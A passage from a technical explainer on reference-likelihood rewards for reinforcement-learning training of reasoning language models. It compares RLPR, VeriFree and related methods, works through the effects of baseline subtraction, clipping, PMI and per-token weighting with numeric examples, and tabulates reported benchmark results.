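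The plain product also seems more likely than the geometric mean to have caused the 22-point loss. When traces differ only slightly in average log-probability, their geometric means differ almost in proportion, so GRPO would give them nearly the same advantages with either score. The average log-probability worked well for Kwiatkowski and colleagues, so a 22-point loss from the geometric mean would be hard to reconcile with their result. The plain product, however, has an obvious weakness on long references.

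But vanishing rewards can't be the whole explanation, because training with the sequence likelihood made the model worse. Its score fell from 41.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA and from 37.6% to 34.2% on Minerva. A reward too small to learn from should have left the scores about where they were. GRPO may have enlarged small, noisy reward differences into full-sized updates, although the filter that drops questions with a low standard deviation should have removed many of the questions where this would happen.

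### A broader comparison

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the formulas on both short and long answers. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets:

- MATH, with about 7,000 competition problems that have short answers
- DeepScaleR, with about 39,000 more problems of this type
- NuminaProof, with about 50,000 theorems and their proofs
- Alpaca, with about 50,000 general instructions and mostly long responses

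They used 32 rollouts per question for the main short-answer results and four for the long-answer results. For short answers, they measured *greedy* accuracy, where the policy always writes its most likely next token, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Exact matching doesn't work for proofs, so for long answers they measured the reference's perplexity, where lower is better. Each table cell gives the Llama result first and the Qwen result second.

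| Reward | MATH accuracy (%) | DeepScaleR accuracy (%) | NuminaProof perplexity | Alpaca perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 / 21.2 | 10.1 / 14.0 | 3.62 / 3.27 | 3.85 / 4.04 |
| Sequence probability | 44.2 / 56.5 | 31.8 / 38.7 | 3.62 / 3.27 | 4.84 / 3.66 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 56.8 | 32.4 / 37.9 | 3.04 / 2.77 | 2.56 / 2.44 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7 / 56.1 | 32.2 / 38.1 | 3.06 / 2.78 | 2.57 / 2.44 |
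| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 57.4 | 30.8 / 39.2 | 3.05 / 2.78 | 2.59 / 2.46 |

On short answers, the four rewards are within 1.7 points of each other for each model and dataset, and none is consistently best. These are averages of only two runs, so the differences could easily be chance. With four rollouts per question, the gaps grow to as much as 2.9 points, but still no reward is consistently best.

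A reward from an exact-match checker did about as well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that every likelihood reward beat it with 32 rollouts, but in their results for Qwen on DeepScaleR, the checker led to 38.3%, slightly more than either logarithmic reward.

On proofs, training with the sequence probability changed almost nothing, as expected from the arithmetic. On Alpaca, it made Llama worse and Qwen slightly better. A likely reason is that a few Alpaca responses are short enough for their probability not to vanish, and these dominated the training.

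The other three rewards greatly improved perplexity on long answers, but this is weak evidence that they rewarded good reasoning. Supervised training on the reference answers, without any reasoning, gave perplexities within about 0.03 of theirs. The reasoning traces had also shrunk to a few tokens. In these experiments, each likelihood reward also trains the policy to write the reference after its trace, and the improvement probably comes from this part of the update. On long references, this part vanishes for the sequence probability but not for the other three rewards.

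### Does reference length explain the disagreement?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no clear benefit from averaging when references were short, whereas Yu and colleagues found an enormous benefit on their own data. The difference in data explains these results fairly well. MATH and DeepScaleR answers are usually a number or a short expression, while Yu and colleagues trained on about 77,000 general questions without limiting the length of the references. The plain product of token probabilities should do badly on many of those questions.

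Yu and colleagues also ran VeriFree, which uses short references, on the same 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 47.6% on TheoremQA and 49.0% on Minerva, about 14 points better than RLPR with the sequence likelihood. This fits the explanation, but it isn't a clean test because VeriFree also trains on the reference answers and uses RLOO.

The main counterevidence is VeriFree's own run with longer references. These came from the same source as Yu and colleagues' questions and did no visible harm. The training algorithms may explain this, because RLOO leaves the tiny rewards of long references tiny, so they have little effect, whereas GRPO can enlarge them. Running the product and the mean under both algorithms, with the references grouped by length, would be a good test.

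The evidence so far strongly supports avoiding the plain product of token probabilities on long references. It doesn't show that the mean token probability is better than the average log-probability, since the only direct comparison found them about equal.

### Easy tokens hide the important ones

Averaging per token keeps the reward from vanishing on long references, but it also dilutes the effect of the tokens that depend on the reasoning. Suppose 5 tokens in a 100-token reference state the result, and good reasoning raises their probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The policy has gone from probably wrong to probably right, yet the mean token probability rises by only 0.04.

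This matters mainly because the probabilities of the other 95 tokens also vary between traces. If they didn't, GRPO would scale the small difference up. But another trace written in the style of the reference might raise each of those 95 probabilities from 0.90 to 0.95 without making the result any more likely. This raises the mean by 0.0475, so that trace gets a higher reward than the one with the right result.

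Logarithms are more robust here. Raising the five important tokens from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 11.0 nats to the log-probability, while raising the other 95 from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 5.1. Averaging divides both gains by 100, so the five important tokens still contribute more. But a logarithm gives the same large weight to an unlikely synonym as to an unlikely result. Weighting tokens by how much they depend on the reasoning is a more direct remedy, if a trainer can identify the tokens that do.

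Long references also get easier to predict as they go on, because each prediction is conditioned on all the earlier reference tokens, including those the policy would have got wrong. Suppose the question is who overturned the phlogiston theory of combustion, and the reference is "Lavoisier, by weighing the products of combustion". If the trace leads to Priestley, the policy gives "Lavoisier" a low probability. But once the name is in context, the policy can predict much of the rest from what it has learned about Lavoisier, however bad the trace was.

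Suppose the first token has probability 0.9 after a good trace and 0.1 after a bad one, and every later token has probability 0.95 after both. With two tokens, the mean token probabilities are 0.925 and 0.525, a gap of 0.40. With ten tokens, they are 0.945 and 0.865, a gap of only 0.08, and the bad trace scores higher than most good traces would on a harder reference.

The higher level cancels out when trainers compare rollouts of the same question, and GRPO also corrects for the smaller gap. But Yu and colleagues' filter may still drop such a question, even if its traces differ greatly in quality.

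### Length trends that survive averaging

Research on a related problem shows that averaging per token can replace one length trend with another. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, studied whether a model's probabilities can be used to identify its own poor outputs. They tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on translation, and two of those models on summarization and school-level arithmetic problems. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line to the relationship between output length and uncertainty in 2,000 examples.

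Uncertainty measured by the negative log-probability rose with length in all 24 translation tests, with slopes from 0.20 to 0.63 on a normalized scale. After dividing by the number of tokens, it fell with length in all 24, with slopes from −0.004 to −0.175, and all but two of these trends were statistically significant. Averaging per token therefore weakened the length trend in translation but also reversed it.

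For summaries, averaging per token reversed the trend with length and made it steeper, changing the slopes from 0.14 and 0.05 to −0.26 and −0.30. The likely reason is that later tokens are easier to predict, although Vashurin and colleagues didn't test this. Reference answers might behave differently, since these models were scoring text they had generated themselves.

Their correction subtracts the fitted line. If u is the uncertainty of an output and L is its length, the corrected score is

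u − (αL + β)

where α and β come from earlier examples. The correction removes any straight-line relationship with length, including one that reflects real differences in quality. On the arithmetic problems, longer outputs were less accurate, probably because harder problems need more steps. A score that ignores length completely would lose this useful information.

Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line to measured quality against length and use it to restore the real trend. On the arithmetic problems, this made average log-probability better at identifying wrong answers. Its score rose from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

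They skip the second step for translation because they consider translation quality largely independent of length. But one of their quality measures fell significantly with length for all three models on a German-English dataset, so even for translation the simple correction may remove a real relationship between length and quality.

For a reference-likelihood reward, subtracting such a line would often have no effect, because it lowers the reward of every rollout of a question by the same amount, which cancels when those rollouts are compared with each other. It could matter if a trainer compares rewards across questions, or uses them without a baseline, as VeriFree does when it trains on the reference answer. But if long references tend to belong to hard questions, the correction would make those questions look easier than they are. Preventing this would require graded answers, which reference-likelihood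 rewards are meant to make unnecessary.

### One wording or a mixture?

Whether the reward is a probability or its logarithm also affects what the policy learns when references vary in wording. Suppose 60% of the references in a dataset write a number as "8" and 40% write it as "eight", each as a single token, and the form can't be predicted from the question. The policy always answers correctly, writing "8" with probability q and "eight" with probability 1 − q.

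If the reward is the probability, the policy expects to earn

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The best strategy is always to write "8". If the reward is the logarithm, the policy expects to earn

0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.6. The best strategy is to match the split in the data, because giving "eight" a probability near zero costs a great deal whenever it turns out to be the reference. The same argument applies if the policy is 60% sure of one number and 40% sure of another.

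| Policy | Exact matches, greedy | Exact matches, sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the split (q = 0.6) | 60% | 52% | 1.96 |
| Nearly always writes "8" (q = 0.99) | 60% | 59.8% | 6.35 |

So a logarithmic reward should lead to similar greedy accuracy, lower accuracy when the policy samples its answers at random from its own probabilities, and much better perplexity. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this pattern for both models on both short-answer datasets. These are their results for Qwen on DeepScaleR:

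| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match checker | 38.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Sequence probability | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Mean token probability | 39.2 | 28.8 | 2.33 |
| Average log-probability | 38.1 | 25.8 | 2.02 |
| Log-probability | 37.9 | 25.8 | 1.80 |

Across the four combinations of model and dataset, sampling lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 points after training with the log-probability, but by 2 to 3 points after training with the sequence probability. The checker's results suggest that the poor perplexity comes from the lack of a logarithm. The checker doesn't use the reference's probability, but its expected reward is proportional to the chance of a match, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. Training with it led to the worst perplexity.

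Exact matching counts "eight" as wrong when the reference is "8", so some of the sampled answers counted as mistakes may be correct. The results therefore don't separate the spread caused by wording from the spread caused by uncertainty about the answer.

The mean token probability is also linear, but its results are closer to those of the logarithmic rewards, possibly because it still rewards later tokens when the first one is unlikely. If a reference begins with wording that the policy almost never uses, the sequence probability is near zero whatever follows. The mean still rises if the policy predicts the rest well, so training continues to reward accurate prediction of unusual references.

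Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested JEPO, a method by Tang and colleagues that averages the reference's probability over a group of traces before taking the logarithm. One trace can then lead to "8" and another to "eight" without a heavy penalty for either. With four rollouts per question, JEPO's sampled accuracy was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than the log-probability reward's, but its greedy accuracy was usually similar. This supports the idea that the log-probability reward lowers sampled accuracy by making each trace cover several possible answers.

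On short references, the choice of formula hardly matters to users who always take the most likely answer, but it still affects training. Once a policy writes "8" 99% of the time, any question whose reference is "eight" has a sequence probability of at most 0.01, and the RLOO advantages are too small to change the policy much. With a logarithmic reward, a policy that keeps "eight" at 40% after every trace avoids this problem, because the wording adds the same log 0.4 to every rollout's reward and cancels in the advantage.

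## What does subtracting a no-reasoning baseline remove, and what does it leave?

Some reference answers are easy to predict without any reasoning. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the policy may give "yes" a probability of 0.6 before generating any text. A long or oddly worded reference may score close to zero even if the policy can answer correctly. The *no-reasoning baseline* is the reference's score without a reasoning trace. Trainers subtract it so that the reward reflects only what the trace added.

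Subtracting a no-reasoning baseline doesn't change how rollouts of the same question compare with each other, because they all have the same baseline. Any benefit must therefore come from some other effect of the subtraction.

### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) that Holtzman and colleagues used to score multiple-choice options. For an option y and a question x, with P(y) as the option's probability without the question, the formula is

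PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)]

"Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so its probability is low with or without a question about submerging oneself in water. But the question raises that probability a great deal, and PMI measures the increase.

In practice, the estimates of P(y) varied wildly, because language models don't learn to score isolated text and many answers rarely occur on the web. Holtzman and colleagues therefore kept a few words of context in the denominator. To score "it was 3 AM" after "the bar closed because", they divided its probability there by its probability after "because" alone. For CommonsenseQA, the source of the whirlpool bath question, they divided by the option's probability after "? the answer is:". They call this *domain-conditional* PMI, because the denominator measures how likely the option is as a cause, or as an answer, in general.

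With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a science test, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, such as one about ocean water evaporating and condensing in the air. These phrases are common partly because they are true, so dividing by their general probability removes useful evidence.

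Holtzman and colleagues also suggest that averaging per token may work partly as a crude version of the same correction. If all tokens were about equally common, log P(y) would be roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so an answer's length would indicate how unlikely it was in general. But averaging divides by the length, whereas PMI subtracts log P(y).

All of this concerns choices between different strings, each with its own denominator. A reference-likelihood reward scores the same string after different traces, and in their own experiments the correction had no effect in this kind of case. When they reversed the COPA questions so that every option led to the same continuation, plain probability, average log-probability and PMI gave exactly the same accuracy for each of the eight models. PMI's denominator was the probability of the continuation, such as "the bar closed", which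 doesn't depend on the preceding cause.

### RLPR's subtraction and clipping

RLPR uses the same idea with different arithmetic. The policy scores the reference once after the trace and once directly after the question. If r is the mean token probability after the trace and r₀ is the mean token probability without it, the reward is

r̂ = clip(r − r₀, 0, 1)

Clipping replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The upper limit never has an effect, since two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The lower limit applies whenever a trace makes the reference less likely than it would be with no reasoning.

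In the tank example, the tokens of "8 minutes" have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 without reasoning, so the baseline r₀ is their mean, 0.55. Trace A has a mean token probability of 0.775, so its reward is 0.225. Traces B and C have means of 0.5 and 0.45, both below the baseline, so their rewards are 0.

The correction is cheap, because one extra forward pass per question provides the baseline for all of its rollouts.

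### Subtracting probabilities or logarithms

Unlike RLPR's reward, which is a difference of probabilities, PMI is a difference of logarithms and so measures information. Trace A raises the sequence probability of "8 minutes" from 0.18 to 0.57, which provides log(0.57 / 0.18) = 1.15 nats of information about the reference. A misleading trace gets a negative value. Trace B halves the probability, which gives −0.69 nats, and trace C gives −1.44 nats.

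A difference in sequence probability is the change in the chance of an exact match. If one trace raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.10 and another raises it from 0.90 to 0.99, each adds nine exact matches per hundred attempts. But the first raises the log-probability by 2.30 nats and the second by only 0.10. A trainer who cares about accuracy might value the two traces equally, whereas one who wants to reward progress on hard questions would prefer the difference in log-probability.

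RLPR's difference of mean token probabilities measures neither of these unless the reference is a single token. In Trace A, the probability of the number rises by 0.40 and that of the unit by 0.05, so the reward is their average, 0.225.

Subtracting probabilities and subtracting log-probabilities also treat wording differently. Suppose reasoning raises the policy's chance of answering correctly, in any wording, from 20% to 80%. If half of its correct answers use the reference's wording, the reference's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.40. If only a tenth do, it rises from 0.02 to 0.08. Subtracting probabilities then gives a reward of 0.06 instead of 0.30, although the reasoning is just as good. Subtracting log-probabilities gives the same reward in both cases, because the probability rises by a factor of 4 in each.

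Subtracting the no-reasoning baseline removes the effect of wording only if that effect is the same with and without the reasoning trace. If the trace makes the reference's wording more likely, the logarithmic reward also rises.

Strictly, the denominator in the PMI between a trace and the reference is the reference's probability averaged over all the traces the policy might write, whereas the no-reasoning prompt gives its probability when the policy answers immediately. If traces A, B and C were equally common and the only ones possible, the average would be 0.234, compared with 0.18 for the no-reasoning prompt. Trace A would then provide 0.89 nats instead of 1.15, but the differences between the traces would be the same.

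### Why the baseline cancels

The no-reasoning baseline, b, is the same for every rollout of a question, so subtracting it lowers each reward and the group average by the same amount. By the cancellation rule from the first section, this leaves the group-relative advantage unchanged under GRPO and RLOO. The same is true of subtracting log b from the log-probability reward.

Dividing by the baseline b without taking a logarithm multiplies every reward for the question by 1/b. GRPO removes this factor, but under RLOO, which keeps it, a question with a baseline of 0.001 would get a thousand times its previous weight. That seems far too much, because the low baseline may reflect only an odd choice of words.

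Clipping breaks the cancellation, because it changes some rewards and not others. The next table shows this for the tank example.

| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.775 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| After subtracting 0.55 | 0.225 | −0.050 | −0.100 |
| After clipping | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage, original reward | +0.200 | −0.075 | −0.125 |
| Advantage, subtraction only | +0.200 | −0.075 | −0.125 |
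| Advantage, subtraction and clipping | +0.150 | −0.075 | −0.075 |

These advantages are computed by subtracting only the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the original advantages 1.40, −0.52 and −0.87, and the clipped ones 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Clipping barely changes trace A's advantage, but training now penalizes the muddled trace B as much as trace C, which supports a different number.

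The subtraction does nothing because the group average is already a baseline. *CoRPO* (2025) treats this average as an estimate of the policy's expected reward on the question. For a reference-likelihood reward, the average measures how well the reference scores after a typical trace from the policy. This is usually a better comparison than the reference's score after no trace, since training is meant to find traces that are better than the typical one.

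### What produced RLPR's gain?

Yu and colleagues nevertheless report that their correction, which they call debiasing, improved results. They tested this by removing one part of the method at a time, in the same experiments that showed the 22-point loss without the mean token probability.

| Version | TheoremQA (%) | Minerva (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without debiasing | 52.7 | 54.1 |
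| Without filtering by standard deviation | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Rule-based checker, same source of questions | 52.2 | 54.9 |

Debiasing raised RLPR's score by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva. Filtering, which drops questions whose rollouts have similar rewards, raised it by 2.9 and 1.4. These gains are modest, but they account for most of RLPR's lead over the rule-based checker. Without debiasing, RLPR was only 0.5 points ahead on TheoremQA and 0.8 points behind on Minerva.

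The version without debiasing uses the original mean token probability, so it lacks both the subtraction and the clipping. RLPR trains with GRPO, where subtraction alone doesn't change the advantages or the standard deviation. The gain, if it is real, must therefore come from clipping, but this is inferred from the algebra because the experiment doesn't separate the two steps.

Clipping negative rewards to zero could help by removing noise from the comparison between bad traces. If two traces both make the reference less likely than no reasoning would, the difference between their rewards may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning. For example, one might repeat more of the reference's vocabulary.

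Clipping could also help by changing which questions the filter drops. It never moves two rewards further apart, so it can only lower a question's standard deviation or leave it unchanged. In the tank example, the standard deviation falls from 0.143 to 0.106. If the three traces had scored 0.50, 0.35 and 0.30, all below the baseline, it would have fallen from 0.085 to zero. At any fixed threshold, the filter therefore drops more questions after clipping. The additional ones are those where few traces improved on a direct answer, and the policy may learn little from them.

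The filter may in turn prevent clipping from doing harm. Suppose only one of eight traces beats the baseline. GRPO gives that trace the same large advantage whether it beat the baseline by 0.3 or by 0.003 (ignoring ε). In the second case, the margin could easily be due to chance differences in wording. The standard deviation of the clipped rewards would be about 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so a filter could keep the first question and drop the second.

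*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes a similar problem with binary rewards. In groups of eight attempts, dividing by the standard deviation scales a question with one success about 1.5 times as much as a question with four, even though the first question's baseline depends on a single successful attempt. The paper's training method subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Clipping creates many groups like the one with a single success, so combining it with GRPO's division looks risky without a filter.

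If clipping and filtering depend on each other in this way, their gains can't simply be added. A run without either would show how much they contribute together.

Chance is another possible explanation. Minerva has only 272 problems, so a gain of 2.4 points is six or seven problems. TheoremQA has 800 questions, and the gain there is about 22. The scores average two attempts per question, which reduces the noise from sampling answers, but training the same model twice can also give different results. Yu and colleagues report one score for each version and don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

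Training with subtraction but without clipping would be the decisive experiment. Apart from random variation, it should give the same result as training without debiasing. If it gave the full gain instead, the training procedure would have to differ from the formulas in some way. Yu and colleagues have released their dataset, code and training scripts for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so other researchers could run this test.

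### Clipping favors gambles

Clipping also changes which strategy gets the most reward, because it gives a terrible trace the same reward as a slightly bad one. Suppose the baseline is 0.55 and the policy can approach a question in two ways. A cautious approach always gives the reference a mean token probability of 0.60. A risky one gives it 0.80 half the time and 0.30 the other half.

| | Cautious approach | Risky approach |
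|---|---|---|
| Average mean token probability | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average reward after subtraction | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average reward after clipping | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The cautious approach is better on average, but the clipped reward favors the risky one. This may be useful early in training by encouraging the policy to try unusual approaches, but it would be a poor incentive for a policy that people need to rely on. RLPR's average benchmark scores can't show whether the policy becomes riskier. A trainer could look for this by checking whether the policy's answers to the same question become less consistent during training.

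Clipping also removes all the signal from a question if no trace beats the baseline. Every reward is then zero, and so is the standard deviation. According to *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026), the usual convention for groups with equal rewards is to set every advantage to zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update. If each trace independently has a 50% chance of beating the baseline, 0.4% of groups of eight lose their signal this way. The share rises to 43% at a 10% chance and 66% at 5%.

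On the questions lost this way, the policy's reasoning is currently worse than its guesses, and some of these may be where it most needs to improve. If the policy sampled only traces B and C, the unclipped reward would still favor the muddled trace over the one that supports a wrong number, while the clipped reward would score them equally. Whether clipping removes a useful signal or a misleading one depends on why the better trace scored higher, which we can't determine from the likelihoods alone.

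### When the subtraction does matter

A trainer who samples only one rollout per question has no group average to subtract. In the tank example, every original reward is positive, so training would make even trace C more probable whenever the policy sampled it. Training would still favor trace A in the long run because its reward is larger, but progress would be noisy. Subtracting the no-reasoning baseline without clipping leaves trace A's reward positive and makes the other two negative. This doesn't change the expected direction of the update, because the baseline doesn't depend on the trace, but it can greatly reduce the noise.

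Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older training algorithm, usually gets its baseline from a second model that predicts the reward. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that this second model is often about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. The second model also can't fully predict a reference-likelihood reward if it sees only the question and the trace, because the reward depends on how the dataset words the answer. The no-reasoning baseline also depends on that wording, so it could still be useful with PPO.

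Subtraction also matters when trainers compare different questions. Suppose the reference for one question scores 0.90 without reasoning and 0.92 with it, while the reference for another rises from 0.05 to 0.45. Without subtraction, the first has the higher reward, but reasoning helped much more on the second. A trainer choosing questions for the next round would prefer the second, and could only identify it by looking at the improvement. Checking whether a dataset rewards reasoning at all also requires looking at the improvement.

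Subtracting the baseline doesn't affect filtering by standard deviation unless the trainer also clips the rewards. The filter depends on how much the rewards for a question's traces differ from each other, and subtracting the same baseline from each reward doesn't change those differences.

The baseline also wouldn't cancel in the weight that VeriFree gives to training on the reference answer, but subtracting it there could do harm. The sequence probability is 0.09 after trace B and 0.18 with no reasoning, so the weight would become −0.09 and training would push the policy away from the correct answer after that trace. Clipping the weight at zero would prevent this.

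Trainers must also treat the baseline as a fixed number when they compute the update. The difference between the two scores grows if the reference becomes more likely after reasoning or less likely without it. An update that optimized both scores directly would therefore train the policy to answer badly when it doesn't reason.

### Removing a preference doesn't always raise accuracy

Comparisons between different answers provide the best evidence of what the correction does when it doesn't cancel. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested the correction on vision-language models, which answer questions about images and tend to choose longer options even when the image contradicts them.

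The researchers used GPT-4o to write several versions of each question. In one version, the correct description of the image was short and the three wrong ones were long, and in another, these lengths were reversed. They corrected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores in two ways. PMI subtracted each option's log-probability without the image, and length normalization divided each option's log-probability by its number of tokens.

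Each cell below gives the accuracy when the correct option was shorter, followed by the accuracy when it was longer.

| Questions | No correction (%) | PMI (%) | Length normalization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 26.6 / 93.4 | 46.5 / 74.5 | 41.9 / 85.8 |
| Dogs | 33.2 / 90.8 | 48.5 / 73.5 | 48.5 / 82.3 |
| Birds, with species names | 50.7 / 93.9 | 69.1 / 75.7 | 64.7 / 89.2 |
| Dogs, with breed names | 58.8 / 93.3 | 69.7 / 78.5 | 67.0 / 86.7 |

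Both corrections helped in every test where the correct option was shorter and hurt in every test where it was longer. For PMI, the gains and losses nearly cancelled, changing average accuracy by −2.0 to +0.5 points. Length normalization did somewhat better, raising average accuracy by 0.8 to 4.7 points.

The longer option still had an advantage in all four tests after the PMI correction, so PMI did not overcorrect. On the bird questions without species names, the model's accuracy was 64.9% when all the options were long and 93.4% when the correct option was longer, so part of the higher score came from its bias toward longer options. PMI removed some of that gain but did little to help the model tell right descriptions from wrong ones.

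Atabuzzaman and colleagues had a similar result with a correction that uses the answer from the model's earlier layers when they disagree with the final layers in a way related to length. On the same bird questions, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 45.5% when the correct option was shorter, but fell from 93.4% to 24.7% when it was longer. The correction improved both figures only when the researchers specified whether to expect a short or a long correct answer, which nobody would know in normal use.

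These tests use one model and artificial differences in length, and they compare answers rather than reasoning traces. They are most relevant to trainers who compare scores across questions. These trainers should check the correction separately on short and long references, because an average over both could hide large changes in opposite directions.

### Guessable answers leave little room for improvement

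If a reference scores 0.9 without reasoning, subtracting that baseline limits the reward to 0.1, even for a perfect trace. That limit seems reasonable when the policy can guess the answer, but the mean token probability may also be high because most of the reference's tokens are easy to predict. The ten-token reference in the previous section scored 0.865 when its first token had a probability of 0.1 and the others had 0.95. With that score as the baseline, the reward could be at most 0.135, although the policy would very likely get the important first word wrong without reasoning.

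A difference of logarithms is less vulnerable to this. The sequence probability in this example is 0.1 × 0.95⁹, or 0.063, so a perfect trace could earn 2.8 nats, about 2.3 of them from the first token.

### A strange prompt makes a bad baseline

Computing the baseline requires a prompt with no reasoning, which might go straight from the question to the answer tag or include an empty pair of reasoning tags. A policy that has always reasoned before answering may never have seen such a prompt, and may give every answer a low probability. The reasoning would then get credit for restoring a familiar format.

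Suppose an unfamiliar prompt lowers the probabilities of "8" and "minutes" to 0.05 and 0.6, so the baseline falls from 0.55 to 0.325. The three traces in the tank example now receive rewards of 0.45, 0.175 and 0.125. Trace C's reward is positive although the trace supports a different number. No reward is below zero, so clipping has no effect, and the group-relative advantages are the same as without correction.

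A baseline that is too high causes the opposite problem. With a baseline of 0.8, every trace in the example would earn zero and the question would drop out of training. The choice of prompt therefore determines how many questions clipping affects, although that choice may have nothing to do with the reasoning.

Holtzman and colleagues had this kind of problem with P(y) and addressed it by keeping the words that indicate what sort of text comes next. For a reasoning policy, the equivalent might be a short, neutral trace such as "The answer is as follows." A trainer could try several of these and check that the baseline stays about the same. If the baseline varies by more than the typical difference between traces, it isn't a reliable threshold for clipping.

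### The baseline changes during training

Scoring the baseline with the current policy has the advantage that the baseline changes as the policy learns. Suppose the policy learns that answers in this dataset usually spell out "minutes" in full. The word becomes more likely both with and without reasoning, so the subtraction removes much of the increase.

But the policy may become worse at answering without reasoning, because it never practises doing so. The baseline would then fall and the measured improvement would rise even if the reasoning had not got any better, so a rising average reward would be misleading evidence of progress. If the policy instead learns to answer more of the training questions without reasoning, the baseline rises and clipping affects more traces.

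A trainer could use a frozen copy of the original model to score the baseline instead. The baseline for each question would then stay fixed, so the trainer would compute it only once. However, anything the policy learned about the dataset's wording would count as an improvement due to reasoning. Neither choice is clearly better. With group-relative advantages and no clipping, the choice makes no difference because either baseline cancels.

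### Traces that repeat the reference's wording

The baseline is computed without a trace, so it can't correct for a trace that happens to make the reference's exact words more likely. Suppose the reference is "8 minutes". Trace F includes that phrase as a rejected candidate and ends with the wrong answer, "12 minutes". Because the phrase already appears in the trace, the policy might give its two tokens probabilities of 0.25 and 0.97. Trace G calculates correctly in seconds and ends with 480, after which the same tokens might have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.80.

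Trace F has a mean token probability of 0.61 and gets a reward of 0.06, while trace G has a mean of 0.475 and gets no reward. Taking logarithms doesn't fix the ranking, because the sequence probability is about 0.24 after F and 0.12 after G. More than half of F's reward comes from the word "minutes", whose probability rose from 0.90 to 0.97 and which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

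In the earlier example where a worse trace scored higher because of its wording, both traces have the same baseline, so no choice of baseline can reverse their order. At most, a baseline above 0.61 would clip both to zero. A reward computed after every step can use the previous step's score as its baseline, but subtracting that score wouldn't remove the effect of a phrase that first appears in the current step.

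## Can the reward be restricted to the tokens that depend on the reasoning?

Most tokens in a long reference answer have nearly the same probability after a good trace as after a bad one, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from the few that depend on the reasoning. A trainer could give those few more weight but would first have to find them. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for tokens whose probability varies a lot across rollouts.

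The problem appears in ParaRev, a dataset in which the policy revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. The reference is the authors' own revision. For one paragraph, the researchers sampled 16 rollouts and ranked them by hand. In one trace, the policy correctly worked out that a section of the paper had moved, and in another it gave up. The log-probability reward was still higher for the trace that gave up, because the better trace had made the token "2" in the reference less likely.

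Only three tokens in the reference, "gives", "existing" and a full stop, varied clearly in likelihood across the 16 traces. Giving these more weight put the two traces in the right order. Someone picking out the important words by hand would probably have missed the full stop. It may have mattered because some traces would have led the policy to continue the sentence.

### From variation to weights

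The Reasoning Reflection Reward, or R3, has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of rollouts for a question.
2. The policy scores every reference token after each trace.
3. For each token, it computes the standard deviation of these probabilities across the group.
4. It adds up each trace's token probabilities, with more weight on tokens that have a larger standard deviation.

Write pᵢⱼ for the probability of reference token j after trace i, and σⱼ for that token's standard deviation across the traces. The reward for trace i is then

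Rᵢ = Σ w(σⱼ) · clip(pᵢⱼ, 0.05, 0.85)

where the sum runs over the reference's tokens and the weight w rises with σⱼ. A setting called ω controls how steeply it rises. If ω is zero, all tokens have equal weight, and without clipping the reward is just the mean token probability.

Clipping replaces probabilities below about 0.05 or above about 0.85 with those limits. The reward therefore doesn't change when the probability of a rare synonym rises from 0.001 to 0.03, or when the policy raises the probability of a token that is already above the upper limit. The upper limit probably matters more, since a long reference usually has many tokens that are easy to predict.

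### A six-token example

Suppose the reference in the tank example is "It takes 8 minutes to fill", with one token per word. As before, "8" has a probability of 0.6 after the correct trace A, 0.1 after the muddled trace B and 0.05 after trace C, which supports a different number. The other five tokens each have a probability of 0.9 after every trace.

The mean token probabilities are 0.850, 0.767 and 0.758. If the weights are proportional to σⱼ, only the token "8" counts, and the scores are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. The gap between A and B grows from 0.083 to 0.5, but GRPO gives the traces the same advantages with either score: 1.41, −0.60 and −0.81. The five steady tokens add a constant to the mean and shrink all the differences by the same factor. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group mean, and the factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

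So weighting makes no difference under GRPO if the unimportant tokens have the same probabilities after every trace, but it helps when those probabilities vary a little. Suppose trace B resembles the reference in style, so that the other five tokens have a probability of 0.80 after A, 0.92 after B and 0.86 after C.

| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "8" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
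| Probability of each other token | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
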